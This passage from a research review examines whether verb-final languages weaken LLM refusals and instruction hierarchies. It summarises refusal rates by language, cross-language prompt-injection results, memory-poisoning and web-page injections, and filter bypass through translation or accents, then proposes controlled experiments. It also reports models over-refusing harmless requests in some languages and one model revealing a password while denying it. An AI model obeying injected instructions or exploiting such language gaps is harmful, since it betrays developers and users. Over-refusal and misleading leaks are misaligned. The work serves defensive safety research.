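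### When a model recognises harm and answers anyway

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, by Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), extended these tests to 23 languages. On average, the three models tested refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones. The models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones internally. The researchers scored each request's harmfulness using a direction calculated only from high-resource languages. In most languages, a random harmful request scored higher than a random harmless one at least 85% of the time. But harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages, so fewer reached the level at which the model normally refuses.

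Resource level and word order are correlated here too. Only one of the ten high-resource languages, Japanese, is normally verb-final, compared with three of the seven medium-resource ones (Korean, Hindi and Persian) and three of the six low-resource ones (Amharic, Burmese and Sinhala).

The same overlap affects *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026), a replication with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The model answered 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Bashkir and Tajik are verb-final, but they also have the fewest resources of the five.

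Ivanova also found limits to the shared representation. Strengthening the English refusal direction reduced the share of answered requests from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, but the model still answered 41% in Bashkir, down from 88%, and 43% in Tajik, down from 92%. Directions calculated from Bashkir and Tajik had no reliable effect in any language, including their own. A model apparently has to refuse fairly consistently in a language before researchers can extract a useful direction from that language.

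### Same word order, different refusal rates

If verb-final order made refusals unreliable, verb-final languages should at least have similar refusal rates. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, tested this indirectly by giving four models the same 199 harmful requests in English and five verb-final Indian languages. Their judge counted offering a safe alternative as a refusal, so models weren't penalized for refusing indirectly. The table shows how often each model refused when the prompt didn't mention monitoring or testing.

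| Model | English | Hindi | Bengali | Tamil | Telugu | Kannada |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.9% | 79.9% | 76.4% | 74.9% | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.9% | 76.4% | 70.4% | 64.8% | 66.8% | 63.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 75.9% | 78.9% | 78.4% | 59.8% | 64.3% | 65.8% |
| Sarvam-M | 82.4% | 80.4% | 79.9% | 80.4% | 76.9% | 77.9% |

Gemma 3 refused 21 percentage points more often in Kannada than in English, while Qwen3 refused 17 points less often. Word order can't explain this difference, because its direction depends on the model. On average, the refusal rate in the five Indian languages was less than 3 points below the English rate, and the rate in Hindi was slightly above it.

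Comparing Hindi and Bengali also gives a rough test of whether the cue's position within the sentence matters. In "I cannot help", Hindi puts the negation before the verb, while Bengali puts it at the end. The refusal rate was lower in Bengali than in Hindi for every model, but the difference was only half a point in two models and at most 6 points.

Some of the figures are less reliable. In Telugu, a native speaker disagreed with 68 of the judge's 320 labels, each time seeing compliance where the judge had counted a refusal. Qwen2.5 hit the length limit in 12% to 22% of its replies to harmful requests in Tamil, Telugu and Kannada, which could have cut off late refusals.

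Gemma 3's high refusal rate in Kannada partly reflects general caution. It refused 14.5% of harmless requests in Kannada and 1.0% in English. All four models refused more harmless requests in each Indian language than in English, so a model can refuse harmless requests too often and harmful ones too rarely in the same language.

The low refusal rates in Kannada were also easy to raise. When Garg and colleagues told Qwen3 that it was taking a formal safety test, its refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 63.8% to 88.9% in Kannada and from 80.9% to 91.5% in English. The gap between the languages shrank from 17 points to less than 3, although the Kannada verbs still came at the end.

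## Do verb-final languages make instructions easier to override?

Verb-final languages probably don't make instructions easier to override, at least when the whole prompt is in one language. In the most careful test so far, attempts to override an instruction worked about as often in all-Hindi prompts as in all-English ones. In another test, attacks succeeded much more often in Japanese than in English, but models also resisted them poorly in Swahili, which has the same basic word order as English.

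An override involves two conflicting instructions, and word order could affect either one. If a late verb weakens an instruction, a Turkish system message should be easier to override, but a Turkish injection should also be easier to resist.

### Two instructions in six languages

*Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (Moon, Hwang and Jung, 2026) varies the language of each of two conflicting instructions separately. Its benchmark, XIH-Bench, covers conflicts between any two of three sources: the system message, the user and tool output. It uses all 36 combinations of English, German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Hindi, including the six in which both instructions are in the same language. Of these languages, only Hindi is consistently verb-final.

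The conflicts come from four domains:

| Domain | Higher-ranked instruction | Lower-ranked instruction | What counts as compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-following | use one format, such as JSON | use another, such as XML | a program finds the first format |
| Task execution | translate a passage into Korean | answer a question about it | the reply overlaps enough with a Korean translation |
| Safety | grant access only for the correct code | grant access without the code | the model neither grants access nor leaks the code or the system message |
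| Persona | adopt one persona | adopt a different one | another model matches the reply to the first persona |

Every case is either a conflict version, with both instructions, or a reference version, with only the higher-ranked one. Each domain except safety has 21,600 cases, 100 for each combination of three kinds of conflict, two versions and 36 language pairs. The safety domain has 14,094 because its reference version has no second instruction to translate. Moon and colleagues ran all 78,894 cases on 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba and Mistral.

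They measured the hierarchy compliance rate:

compliance rate = score with the conflict / score without it

For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 98.5 when nothing contradicted an English system message and 66.7 when English tool output did. Its compliance rate was therefore 66.7 / 98.5 = 67.7%. In Hindi, the scores were 85.0 and 45.1, a rate of 53.1%. The conflict score was 21.6 points lower in Hindi than in English, but Sonnet also did worse in Hindi without a conflict. Dividing by the no-conflict reference score adjusts for that and leaves a gap of 14.6 percentage points.

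### Hindi against Hindi, and Hindi against English

The table averages compliance rates over all the models and the three kinds of conflict. A high figure in the third column means that instructions in that language were easy to override.

| Language | Higher-ranked instruction in this language | Lower-ranked instruction in this language | Both in this language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 56.7% | 51.9% | 51.9% |
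| German | 55.8% | 55.1% | 53.8% |
| Chinese | 53.7% | 52.4% | 50.1% |
| Spanish | 53.1% | 54.2% | 50.5% |
| French | 52.9% | 54.8% | 51.1% |
| Hindi | 52.1% | 56.0% | 51.7% |

Hindi instructions were the weakest in the higher-ranked position and the easiest to override in the lower-ranked position, as we would expect if late verbs weaken instructions. But in the higher-ranked position, French and Spanish instructions were within about a point of Hindi, even though both languages are SVO.

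When both instructions were in Hindi, compliance was almost the same as in English and slightly higher than in French, Spanish or Chinese. A late verb might still weaken both instructions equally, so that the effects cancel out. Even then, the system message would be no easier to override than in English for a developer whose users and documents are all in Hindi.

Hindi instructions did worse than English ones when the two conflicted. Models followed a higher-ranked English instruction over a Hindi one 60.9% of the time on this measure, but a higher-ranked Hindi instruction over an English one only 50.6% of the time. Moon and colleagues suggest that models follow English best, which helps when the English instruction ranks higher and hurts when the model should ignore it. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Google DeepMind's Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025)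 likewise found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack. They warn against mistaking a model's inability to follow an instruction for security.

Hindi's disadvantage also depends on which instructions conflict. When the system message conflicted with tool output, compliance was 53.3% if the system message was in Hindi and 61.0% if it was in English. When it conflicted with a user message, compliance was 41.8% in Hindi and 48.6% in English. But when a user's instruction conflicted with tool output, compliance was slightly higher in Hindi (61.2%) than in English (60.4%). Word order doesn't explain why the disadvantage disappears, because the verb comes just as late in a Hindi user message as in a Hindi system message.

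Hindi's results also vary by model. Hindi was the weakest language for the higher-ranked instruction in five of the 13 models, and the easiest to override as the language of the lower-ranked instruction in six. In Llama 3.1 70B, it was the second-strongest language for the higher-ranked instruction, one point behind English. In GPT-5-nano, Hindi was the hardest language to override, but it is unclear by how much because the paper reports two different figures. Its summary gives a compliance rate of 71.0% when the lower-ranked instruction was in Hindi, while its detailed results average 82.5%, almost the same as for German.

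### Guarding an access code in Hindi

Hindi had the highest compliance in the safety domain, which is the closest to the password example. The next table shows compliance by the language of the higher-ranked instruction, averaged over six of the models.

| Domain | English | German | Spanish | French | Chinese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-following | 72.5% | 70.8% | 71.2% | 70.6% | 72.0% | 67.9% |
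| Task execution | 50.5% | 47.4% | 45.8% | 46.8% | 43.9% | 43.8% |
| Safety | 50.2% | 49.7% | 48.4% | 45.5% | 46.1% | 54.0% |
| Persona | 74.2% | 73.3% | 68.1% | 70.4% | 64.7% | 65.5% |

If late verbs made a rule easier to override, we would expect performance in Hindi to be poor in the safety domain too, but it was not. Performance in Chinese, an SVO language, was about as weak as in Hindi for task execution and slightly weaker for persona conflicts.

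Part of Hindi's lead in the safety domain may come from how Moon and colleagues calculate the compliance rate. A model that never grants access resists every attack, but in the reference version it fails whenever someone gives the correct code. If half the codes were correct, such a model would score 50 without an attack and 100 with one, for a rate of 200%. A model that had trouble interpreting the Hindi rule and rarely granted access could therefore look especially secure.

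### Each model has its own favourites

Which language gets the most compliance also depends on who made the model. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B complied most when the higher-ranked instruction was in Chinese, at 25.2%, against 19.7% to 20.9% for the other languages. Mistral-Small, from a French company, complied most when it was in German (40.6%) or Spanish (37.7%). Its rates for Hindi and Chinese were both 30.5%, although the two languages put the verb in different places.

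Moon and colleagues attribute these preferences to specialised training, since Alibaba promotes Qwen's ability in Chinese and Mistral promotes its models' ability in European languages. That may be right for these two models, but Mistral's two smaller models complied most with Chinese and least with Spanish.

They also argue that a model's favoured languages are harder to override. The evidence for that is weaker because it depends on including Hindi, which Mistral-Small and Qwen3-30B ignored more easily than the other languages. Mistral-Small's compliance rate was 46.0% when the lower-ranked instruction was in Hindi and between 31.7% and 35.0% when it was in another language. Qwen3-30B's was 27.5% for Hindi and between 18.7% and 20.5% for the rest. Without Hindi, Chinese was no harder to override in Qwen3-30B than the other languages, and the European languages were no harder to override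 in Mistral-Small than English and Chinese.

GPT-5 had almost no such problem. Its average compliance was above 95% for every language in both positions. It complied 97.6% of the time when the higher-ranked instruction was in Hindi and 96.1% when it was in English. When both instructions were in Hindi, its compliance was at least 97% in all three kinds of conflict. Its lowest result for any pair of languages was 88.8%, with a Chinese system message and a Spanish user message.

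Model size alone doesn't explain GPT-5's success. Compliance was nearly the same in Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen3-30B did much worse than the smaller Qwen3-4B. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so developers have known for over a year how to train a model that rarely lets a Hindi instruction be overridden, at least in conflicts as simple as these.

### Why conflicts across languages are easier

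Models complied more often when the two instructions were in different languages. Moon and colleagues call this the language boundary effect. They calculate it for a pair of languages by averaging the two mixed arrangements and subtracting the average of the two same-language ones:

effect for English and Hindi = (60.9 + 50.6) / 2 − (51.9 + 51.7) / 2 ≈ 4 points

The average effect was 3.0 points. It was positive in 12 of the 13 models and in all 15 language pairs, where it ranged from 2.2 to 4.0 points.

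Moon and colleagues suggest that a change of language helps the model tell the two sources apart. When a system message and a web page are both in English, the model can distinguish them only by the special markers and the content. If the web page is in German, every word is another clue to its source. In earlier work, adding information about the source directly to each token's representation also helped models follow the right instruction, which supports the general idea. But Moon and colleagues didn't look inside the models to test their explanation, so it remains a hypothesis.

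A different verb position doesn't seem to be a helpful clue. Hindi's word order differs most from those of the other five languages, yet the effect averaged 2.9 points for the five pairs that include Hindi and 3.1 for the ten that don't. English and Hindi, which differ in verb position, had the largest effect (4.0 points). Hindi and Chinese also differ in verb position, but they had the smallest effect (2.2 points), the same as English and Chinese, which are both SVO.

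The effect remained when Moon and colleagues controlled for each instruction's language, the model, the domain and the kind of conflict. Across the three domains they could analyse this way, a conflict reduced the score by 2.4 points less when the instructions were in different languages (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.8). The benefit was 4.1 points in rule-following and 3.1 in task execution, with none in persona conflicts. The GPT models also showed no clear benefit, presumably because GPT-5 had little room to improve.

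Most of the benefit came from conflicts between a user and tool output, where compliance was 6.2 points higher with two languages than with one. The gain was only 1.3 points for conflicts between a system message and tool output, and 1.6 for those between a system message and a user. A developer therefore can't expect much protection from writing the system message in a different language from the user's. Models follow a Hindi system message slightly less often when the conflicting instruction is in English than when it is in Hindi, because the advantage of English instructions outweighs the benefit of using two languages.

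### More successful injections in Japanese

The largest gap between a verb-final language and English comes from the joint exercise by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which used 251 prompts covering 16 types of injection. Japan's institute reported how often the attacks succeeded in Japanese and English. The brackets give rough 95% confidence intervals, based on the formula:

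p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

p is the success rate and n is 251. For a rate of 63.7%, the square root is about 0.030, so the margin is about 6 percentage points either way.

| Model | Success in Japanese | Success in English | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 63.7% (58–70%) | 26.3% (21–32%) | 37 points (29–45) |
| Model 2 | 33% (27–39%) | 23% (18–28%) | 10 points (2–18) |

Chance alone is very unlikely to explain the gap for Model 1 and is a doubtful explanation for Model 2. These intervals treat the two languages' results as independent, although the prompts are translations of each other. They also account only for chance in which prompts were in the test, not for errors in translation or scoring.

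Japanese word order was the same for both models, yet the gap was 27 points (roughly 16 to 39) larger in Model 1. One model officially supports only English, while the other also supports Japanese. If Model 1 is the one without Japanese support, that would be an obvious explanation for its larger gap, but we can't tell because the results are anonymous.

The models had trouble in SVO languages too. For at least one model, only about half the replies to injection prompts were acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. Swahili is SVO, so a late verb can't explain its result. Both models also did 8 to 10 points worse in French than in English, about the same as Model 2's gap between Japanese and English.

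The type of attack mattered more than any of these differences between languages. In French, both models resisted more than 90% of attacks that disguise words to get past a safeguard, but only about 20% of those that manipulate the format of the reply. If translation makes one type of attack more or less effective, the average for a language can change a lot without any change in how well the model follows its rules.

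The scoring is also uncertain. The figure of about half acceptable comes from human judgements. Japan's institute ran its own tests with automated scoring, which implies that about 36% of Model 1's Japanese replies and 67% of Model 2's were safe, neither of which is close to half. In every non-English language where the exercise used injection prompts, the automated judge and people disagreed on them more than on any other category.

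Such cases are hard to score. In one French reply, the model refused to reveal the system's password but then mentioned the real one, saying that it wasn't the password. The judge counted this as a successful defence. The French team also found replies that were acceptable only because the model had misunderstood the attack, so poor comprehension in a language can make a model look safer than it is.

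The exercise also departed from the usual test of the instruction hierarchy by putting the system's rules and the user's attack in one message. No markers showed which came from the higher-ranked source, so the model had to infer this from the text alone. This could make wording and word order matter more than in a normal chat application, or it could make the task ambiguous in every language. Some prompts also mixed languages. One had rules in Japanese and an attack in Hindi, so both parts were verb-final but the model had to handle two languages.

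### What translation does to an attack

Shi and colleagues took attacks that an automated search had developed in English to make Gemini 2.0 leak a passport number, and translated them into German, Spanish, French and Chinese. In this small test, translation lowered the success rate of 74% of the attacks. The most successful attacks were especially likely to weaken, while some of the less successful ones improved, most of all in Chinese.

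The way the attacks were selected can explain this pattern without a linguistic cause. The search kept English wordings because they worked, so any rewording is likely to make them less effective. Attacks that had barely succeeded in English changed less because their success rates couldn't fall as far. German is the only one of the four languages that puts many verbs last, and the test was too small and informal to compare word orders. But the pattern does make the Japanese result more surprising, because those attacks were also translations and became more successful.

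A security filter can have an even larger language gap than a model. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026) reports that 25.1% of English attacks got past a filter for AI tutors, compared with 73.5% of attacks in Brazilian Portuguese. This gap is wider than the one between Japanese and English in the joint exercise, although Portuguese is SVO like English. The filter compares messages with a list of known attack patterns, and 34% of the Portuguese patterns had no matching rule. Adding accents to words also got some attacks past the filter. A product that relies on such a filter could be much less secure in Turkish than in English, because the list may miss more Turkish attacks, even if its language model is equally good in both.

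### Injections on real web pages

Word order in the attacker's language may matter less in practice because most attackers write in English. For *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 38,675 pages containing injections, most of which an AI browser had encountered on live websites. On 34,457 of these pages (89%), an injection was at least partly in English. In 24.4% of cases, the injection and the page had no language in common, usually because someone had put an English command on a page in another language.

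English was also the hardest language to override in eight of the 13 models that Moon and colleagues tested. For a Japanese or Turkish developer, a common threat is therefore an English command with an early verb, competing with a system message whose verb comes late. The few points of benefit from the two being in different languages may not help much. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested attacks that plant instructions in an AI agent's long-term memory, using English commands inside documents in 20 other languages. The more effective of two attack methods succeeded in 66% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 87.5% to 99.5% with five other models. An improved defensive prompt cut the rate to 7.5% or less in all six, though a modified attack still succeeded in 55.5% of cases with Kimi K2.6.

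Chen and colleagues also tested how well 16 models detect injections. GPT-6 Astra had the best balance of caught attacks and false alarms, but it still flagged about 14% to 15% of harmless pages. The test set has far too few examples in verb-final languages to compare word orders. It has 8,350 injections with English text, but only 18 in Korean, 17 in Japanese and four each in Hindi, Turkish and Persian. With 17 examples, a detection rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 24 percentage points.

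Even reliable detection rates for each language wouldn't show how often models obey the injections. In 74% of cases where a model followed an injection while doing a task, the same model had flagged that injection in a separate test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages, compared with 1.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

### Harmful requests in newer models

*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports more recent figures by language for harmful requests from users. These requests test a model's safety training rather than its ability to rank conflicting instructions, but the results give some idea of whether verb-final languages remain a weak point. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against open-weight models.

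| Language | Verb-final? | Qwen 27B | gpt-oss | Gemma 31B | Llama 70B | Olmo 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | yes | 0.5% | 0.1% | 4.0% | 5.6% | 18.5% |
| Korean | yes | 0.1% | 0.1% | 5.3% | 11.0% | 15.4% |
| Turkish | yes | 0.1% | 0.2% | 3.1% | 11.5% | 14.1% |
| Bengali | yes | 0.2% | 0.3% | 3.6% | 14.0% | 25.1% |
| Arabic | no | 0.2% | 0.1% | 3.6% | 3.4% | 13.9% |
| Albanian | no | 0.3% | 0.6% | 4.9% | 4.0% | 25.8% |

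Attacks almost never succeeded against Qwen or gpt-oss in any of these languages. Llama did worse in all four verb-final languages than in Arabic and Albanian, which is the closest any model came to the pattern a word-order effect would produce. But its result in Hindi, which Meta officially supports, was much closer to its result in Albanian than to those in Korean, Turkish or Bengali. Olmo did worst in Albanian, which isn't verb-final.

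Attacks on agents over several messages show no consistent pattern either. In *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash was more vulnerable in French, Ukrainian and Urdu than in English, while Qwen3-Next was less vulnerable in Hindi and Telugu. Hindi and Urdu have nearly the same grammar, including the final verb, but different scripts. If the late verb had made Gemini more vulnerable in Urdu, it should have done the same in Hindi, but Gemini's difference between Hindi and English wasn't statistically clear.

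The language of the reply can matter as well as the language of the request. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) tested persuasive requests for help with illegal activities in Punjabi, another verb-final language. Attacks succeeded 68.9% of the time when the model could choose the language of its reply, and 82.2% when the prompt included an instruction to answer in English. The requests were still in Punjabi, so the position of their verbs can't explain the increase. A late refusal cue can't explain it either, because the replies were in English.

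## How could word order be separated from everything else that differs?

Researchers could learn more by comparing two word orders within one language than by comparing Japanese with English again. This test would have its own confounds, though, because speakers rarely use two orders equally often or in the same situations.

### Moving the verb in Turkish

Turkish allows both *şifreyi söyleme* and *söyleme şifreyi* ("don't tell the password"). A test would put each version in the same system message, follow it with the same requests for the password, and count how often the model revealed it. Both versions could start with *lütfen* ("please") to keep the other two words lowercase, since a capital letter might change how the tokeniser splits a word.

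Zhan and colleagues used a matched design like this for word counts. They also ran one wording twice on the same eleven models and got compliance rates of 49.5% and 49.2%. A Turkish study should include a repeat run too, to show how much scores vary when nothing has changed.

Frequency is the most obvious new confound. *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* (2025) found that the orders OSV, OVS, VSO and VOS together made up only 3.07% of clauses with both a subject and an object in a collection of Turkish text. Word order varies more in speech. *Resources for Turkish Dependency Parsing* (2020) cites an older count of 500 spoken utterances in which OSV alone made up 8% and SVO 25%. Neither count is about commands, but models learn mostly from text, so they have probably seen far fewer sentences like *söyleme şifreyi*.

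If the verb-first version worked better despite being rarer, position would be a good explanation. A better result for the verb-last version would be weaker evidence, because the model might simply be more used to that order.

*Söyleme şifreyi* also sounds more conversational, and Turkish speakers normally put something after the verb only if it is already under discussion. Mentioning the password in an earlier sentence would make both versions natural, and native speakers could rate how formal and forceful each one sounds.

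An affirmative pair, *şifreyi söyle* and *söyle şifreyi* ("tell the password"), would help separate the effect of moving the negation from the other effects of changing the word order. (A harmless code word would be better than a password, since safety training may make models refuse to reveal passwords.) Suppose putting the verb first raises compliance with the prohibition from 77% to 80%, but lowers compliance with the command from 88% to 86%. The difference between the two changes is 3 − (−2) = 5 points. If the unusual order itself reduces compliance with both sentences by the same amount, those 5 points come from moving the negation forward.

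Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) used the same logic in *INCLUDE-2.0*, with exam questions in 91 languages. To isolate the effect of missing local knowledge, they measured how accuracy changed between English and the original language on questions about a region, then subtracted the change on questions that don't depend on region, such as mathematics.

### Do models notice an unusual order?

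Models learn which word orders people prefer. Kuribayashi, Ito and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models as an Alternative Evaluator of Word Order Hypotheses*, trained two kinds of Japanese model on 160 million sentences from the web. They took other real sentences, shuffled some of the phrases and asked ten people which version was better. At least nine of the ten agreed on about 2,600 pairs, and the models' choices on these pairs correlated with people's at 0.89 and 0.90.

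The experiment covered the clear cases, and its shuffling left the main verb at the end, so it doesn't show how moving the verb affects models. But a model may follow a wording less reliably simply because it is unusual. With open-weight models, researchers can measure this unusualness as surprisal and check whether compliance drops most in the pairs with the largest difference in surprisal. They can also reorder two phrases before a Japanese verb, such as "to customers" and "the password". If compliance changes as much as it does when the verb moves, the effect isn't specific to the verb.

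Native speakers should accept every wording used. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026), which tested models on scrambled sentences, acknowledges that scrambling changes a sentence's word order and also makes it less well formed. Its Turkish results are also hard to interpret because both models did very badly even on the original sentences.

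### Moving one element at a time in German

In Turkish, the verb and its negation move together, but in German they can move separately. Replacing *verrate das Passwort nicht* ("don't reveal the password") with *du darfst das Passwort nicht verraten* ("you may not reveal the password") moves the main verb to the end but barely moves *nicht*.

However, the first sentence is a command and the second is a statement about what is allowed. Mason's experiment with Claude Code's system prompt suggests that this alone can change compliance. A closer pair would be:

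- *Wichtig ist: Du verrätst das Passwort nicht* ("What matters: you don't reveal the password")
- *Wichtig ist, dass du das Passwort nicht verrätst* ("What matters is that you don't reveal the password")

Both are statements with the same verb form, and the second adds only *dass* ("that"). The remaining difference is that the first puts the rule in a main clause, which might give it more weight.

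Researchers could move only the negation by comparing *verrate niemals das Passwort* with *verrate das Passwort niemals*. Both mean "never reveal the password", and both start with the verb. Replacing *das Passwort* with *das Passwort für das Firmennetz* ("the password for the company network") would delay *niemals* by another three words in the second version. If a late negation is a problem, the gap in how well models follow the two versions should grow with the length of the object. A gap caused by a difference in tone would be less likely to grow this way.

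### Announcing the negation in Japanese

Japanese offers a test in which the verb and its negation stay where they are. The adverb *kesshite*, "by no means", tells the reader that a negation is coming. But if adding it to a prohibition raised compliance, the reason could be that it makes the prohibition more forceful or marks the negation a second time. The test therefore needs four versions of "please do not reveal the password":

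| Adverb | Early | Just before the verb |
|---|---|---|
| *kesshite* (requires a negation) | *kesshite pasuwādo o akasanaide kudasai* | *pasuwādo o kesshite akasanaide kudasai* |
| *zettai ni*, "absolutely" (doesn't) | *zettai ni pasuwādo o akasanaide kudasai* | *pasuwādo o zettai ni akasanaide kudasai* |

The two *kesshite* versions have the same words and much the same force, and differ mainly in when the reader learns that the sentence is negative. The *zettai ni* versions isolate the effect of moving an adverb. If early placement raised compliance from 81% to 85% with *kesshite* and from 82% to 83% with *zettai ni*, the benefit of signaling the negation early would be 4 − 1 = 3 percentage points.

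Early placement shouldn't sound strange, since the usual Japanese order that Kuribayashi and colleagues describe puts adverbs before objects. If it helped the model, that would fit the human evidence that early clues help people anticipate what is coming. A lack of improvement would be harder to interpret, because the model might already handle the late *-nai* well, or might fail to connect *-nai* with a distant adverb. The test can't show whether a late verb matters, since the verb comes last in all four versions.

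### Training models that differ only in word order

The frequency problem disappears if researchers control the training text. They could take one English corpus and make four versions of it:

| | Negation early | Negation late |
|---|---|---|
| Verb early | *not reveal the password* | *reveal the password not* |
| Verb late | *not the password reveal* | *the password reveal not* |

Researchers could train models on versions of the same text that differ only in word order, tune each model on the same instructions in the matching order, and test them all on the same prohibitions. Every model would have seen the same facts and words, and none would be tested in an unfamiliar order.

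Earlier studies trained models on reordered text but did not instruction-tune them. The closest study is by Xu and colleagues. Their program finds a verb and the phrases that depend on it, then reverses their order, so that *give the code to Anna* becomes *to Anna the code give*. The program first removes punctuation and capital letters, so they compared each reordered version with text that had been cleaned in the same way but not reordered.

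Swapping errors are harder to control. About 86% of the verb-object swaps in Japanese were correct, and a smaller share in English. A fairer comparison would add a similar number of misplaced phrases to the unaltered text. The swapping program should also move whole words, because Mayer Martins and colleagues found that splitting words during shuffling can distort comparisons between languages.

Model size is a bigger obstacle, because models as small as those of Xu and colleagues would hardly follow instructions. The late-verb English would also lack the case markers that help readers of Japanese and Turkish, so the experiment should be repeated with Japanese text, moving the verb forward and keeping the case particles.

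Researchers would also need many training runs. Xu and colleagues trained six models on each version, using two designs with three random starting points each. With six pairs, the smallest p-value their statistical test can give is 2/2⁶, or about 0.03, and only if all six pairs differ in the same direction, as they did for late-verb English. Their tests across training used 72 scores per version, but these weren't independent because they were 12 measurements of each of six models. Giving the finished models thousands of prompts wouldn't make up for having so few models.

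### A statistical model for many languages

Experiments within one language can't show whether word order explains the gaps between real languages. For that, researchers could translate the same instructions into many languages and fit a mixed-effects logistic model:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × V + c × N + d × R + controls + language + family + item + model

Here, p is the probability that the model complies. V is 1 if the main verb follows its object and 0 if it doesn't. N is 1 if the negation follows the main verb, and R is the logarithm of the amount of training text in the language. The last four terms are random effects, which let compliance be higher or lower than average for each language, language family, instruction and AI model. Romanou and colleagues used a model of this kind to study the effect of model size. They note that without such terms, a regression treats related results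 as independent and gives confidence intervals that are too narrow.

V and N should describe each sentence rather than its language. English *do not reveal the password* has V = 0 and N = 0, the Hindi prohibition has V = 1 and N = 0, the Turkish one has V = 1 and N = 1, and German *verrate das Passwort nicht* has V = 0 and N = 1. With all four combinations, b and c can be estimated separately.

If the coefficient b is −0.18, a late verb lowers compliance from 50% to about 45.5%, from 80% to 77%, or from 95% to about 94%. The effect is therefore harder to detect in tests that models almost always pass.

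Controlling for grammatical distance from English would remove some of the effect that the study is meant to find, because that distance partly reflects word order. It is one of the measures used in *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026), which compared seven models on 15 benchmarks covering 63 languages. In that paper, script, family, resource class and distance from English together explained 79% of the variance between languages in tests of understanding and 92% in tests of reasoning.

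Their most important predictor was how similarly models represented a language to English. Each standard deviation of similarity was associated with scores 6.5 points higher in understanding and 9.4 points higher in reasoning. If a different word order makes those representations less similar, controlling for similarity would again hide the effect of word order.

### Why the number of families sets the limit

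Hindi, Bengali and Nepali are related, so they aren't three independent tests of the effect of a late verb. The 30-language instruction test by Zeng, Lyu and colleagues had seven SOV languages, but they come from only four families: Indo-European, Turkic, Japonic and Koreanic.

Suppose that families differ in compliance by a standard deviation of 5 points for reasons that the controls miss, and that each family has only one word order. Even with unlimited prompts, the gap between verb-final and other families would have a standard error of:

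5 × √(1/F₁ + 1/F₂)

F₁ and F₂ are the numbers of families in the two groups. With six families in each, the standard error is 2.9 points and the 95% margin of error is about 5.7 points either way, so a study would usually miss a true gap of 3 points. It would need about 44 families in each group to detect that gap 80% of the time. Adding prompts would only make the measurements of the same few families more precise.

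Ignoring language families can produce false findings. *Controlling for Descent and Area in linguistic typology* (2026) describes a proposed rule that SOV languages with the possessor after the noun also put the adjective after the noun. The rule was statistically significant until the analysis controlled for family and region. *Computational Typology* (2025) recommends grouping languages by family in the statistical model and treating a language without known relatives as its own family.

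Language families that include both orders are especially useful. Amharic is verb-final and Hausa is SVO, but both are Afro-Asiatic. Burmese and Mandarin are a similar pair within Sino-Tibetan. But the effect of a late verb could differ between families, in which case each mixed family provides only one estimate of it.

Controlling for language family can make real trends harder to detect. In *Mixed effect models for genetic and areal dependencies in linguistic typology*, Jaeger, Graff and colleagues (2011) used 504 languages from 109 families to re-examine a claim that languages have less varied sound systems the further they are from Africa. The trend was significant when families could differ only in their average, but not when its strength could also vary by family. Their simulations suggested that the data were too sparse to detect even a real trend, partly because 69 of the families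 had only one language in the sample.

### How many prompts would a study need?

For two wordings in one language, the number of prompts does matter. Suppose that a model obeys one wording 80% of the time and the other 77%. If each wording gets its own independent set of prompts, the number needed per wording is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23] / (0.80 − 0.77)² ≈ 2,940

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the study's power, its chance of detecting the difference, at 80%. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, distinguishing 80% from 79% would take about 25,600 prompts per wording.

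Using both wordings with every prompt is more efficient. Some requests for a password are easy to resist and others are hard, whatever the wording, and pairing removes much of this variation. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the formula for pairs, which replaces the part in square brackets with:

0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23 − 2ρ × √(0.80 × 0.20 × 0.77 × 0.23)

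Here, ρ is the correlation between the results of the two wordings on the same prompt.

| Correlation | Prompts needed, each used with both wordings |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,940 |
| 0.3 | 2,060 |
| 0.5 | 1,470 |
| 0.8 | 590 |

With a correlation of 0.5, the model would be expected to obey only the better wording on about 147 of the 1,470 prompts and only the worse wording on about 103. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only these 250 disagreements.

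In 40 comparisons between AI models on public leaderboards, Kotawala found that pairing reduced the number of prompts needed by a median factor of 2.15. The reduction for two wordings could differ, so a pilot study should measure the correlation first. Kotawala also warns about the common shortcut of multiplying the result of a calculator for independent samples by 1 − ρ. With three of the five formulas and tools tested, the shortcut gives half the correct number. Here, it would give about 735 prompts instead of 1,470.

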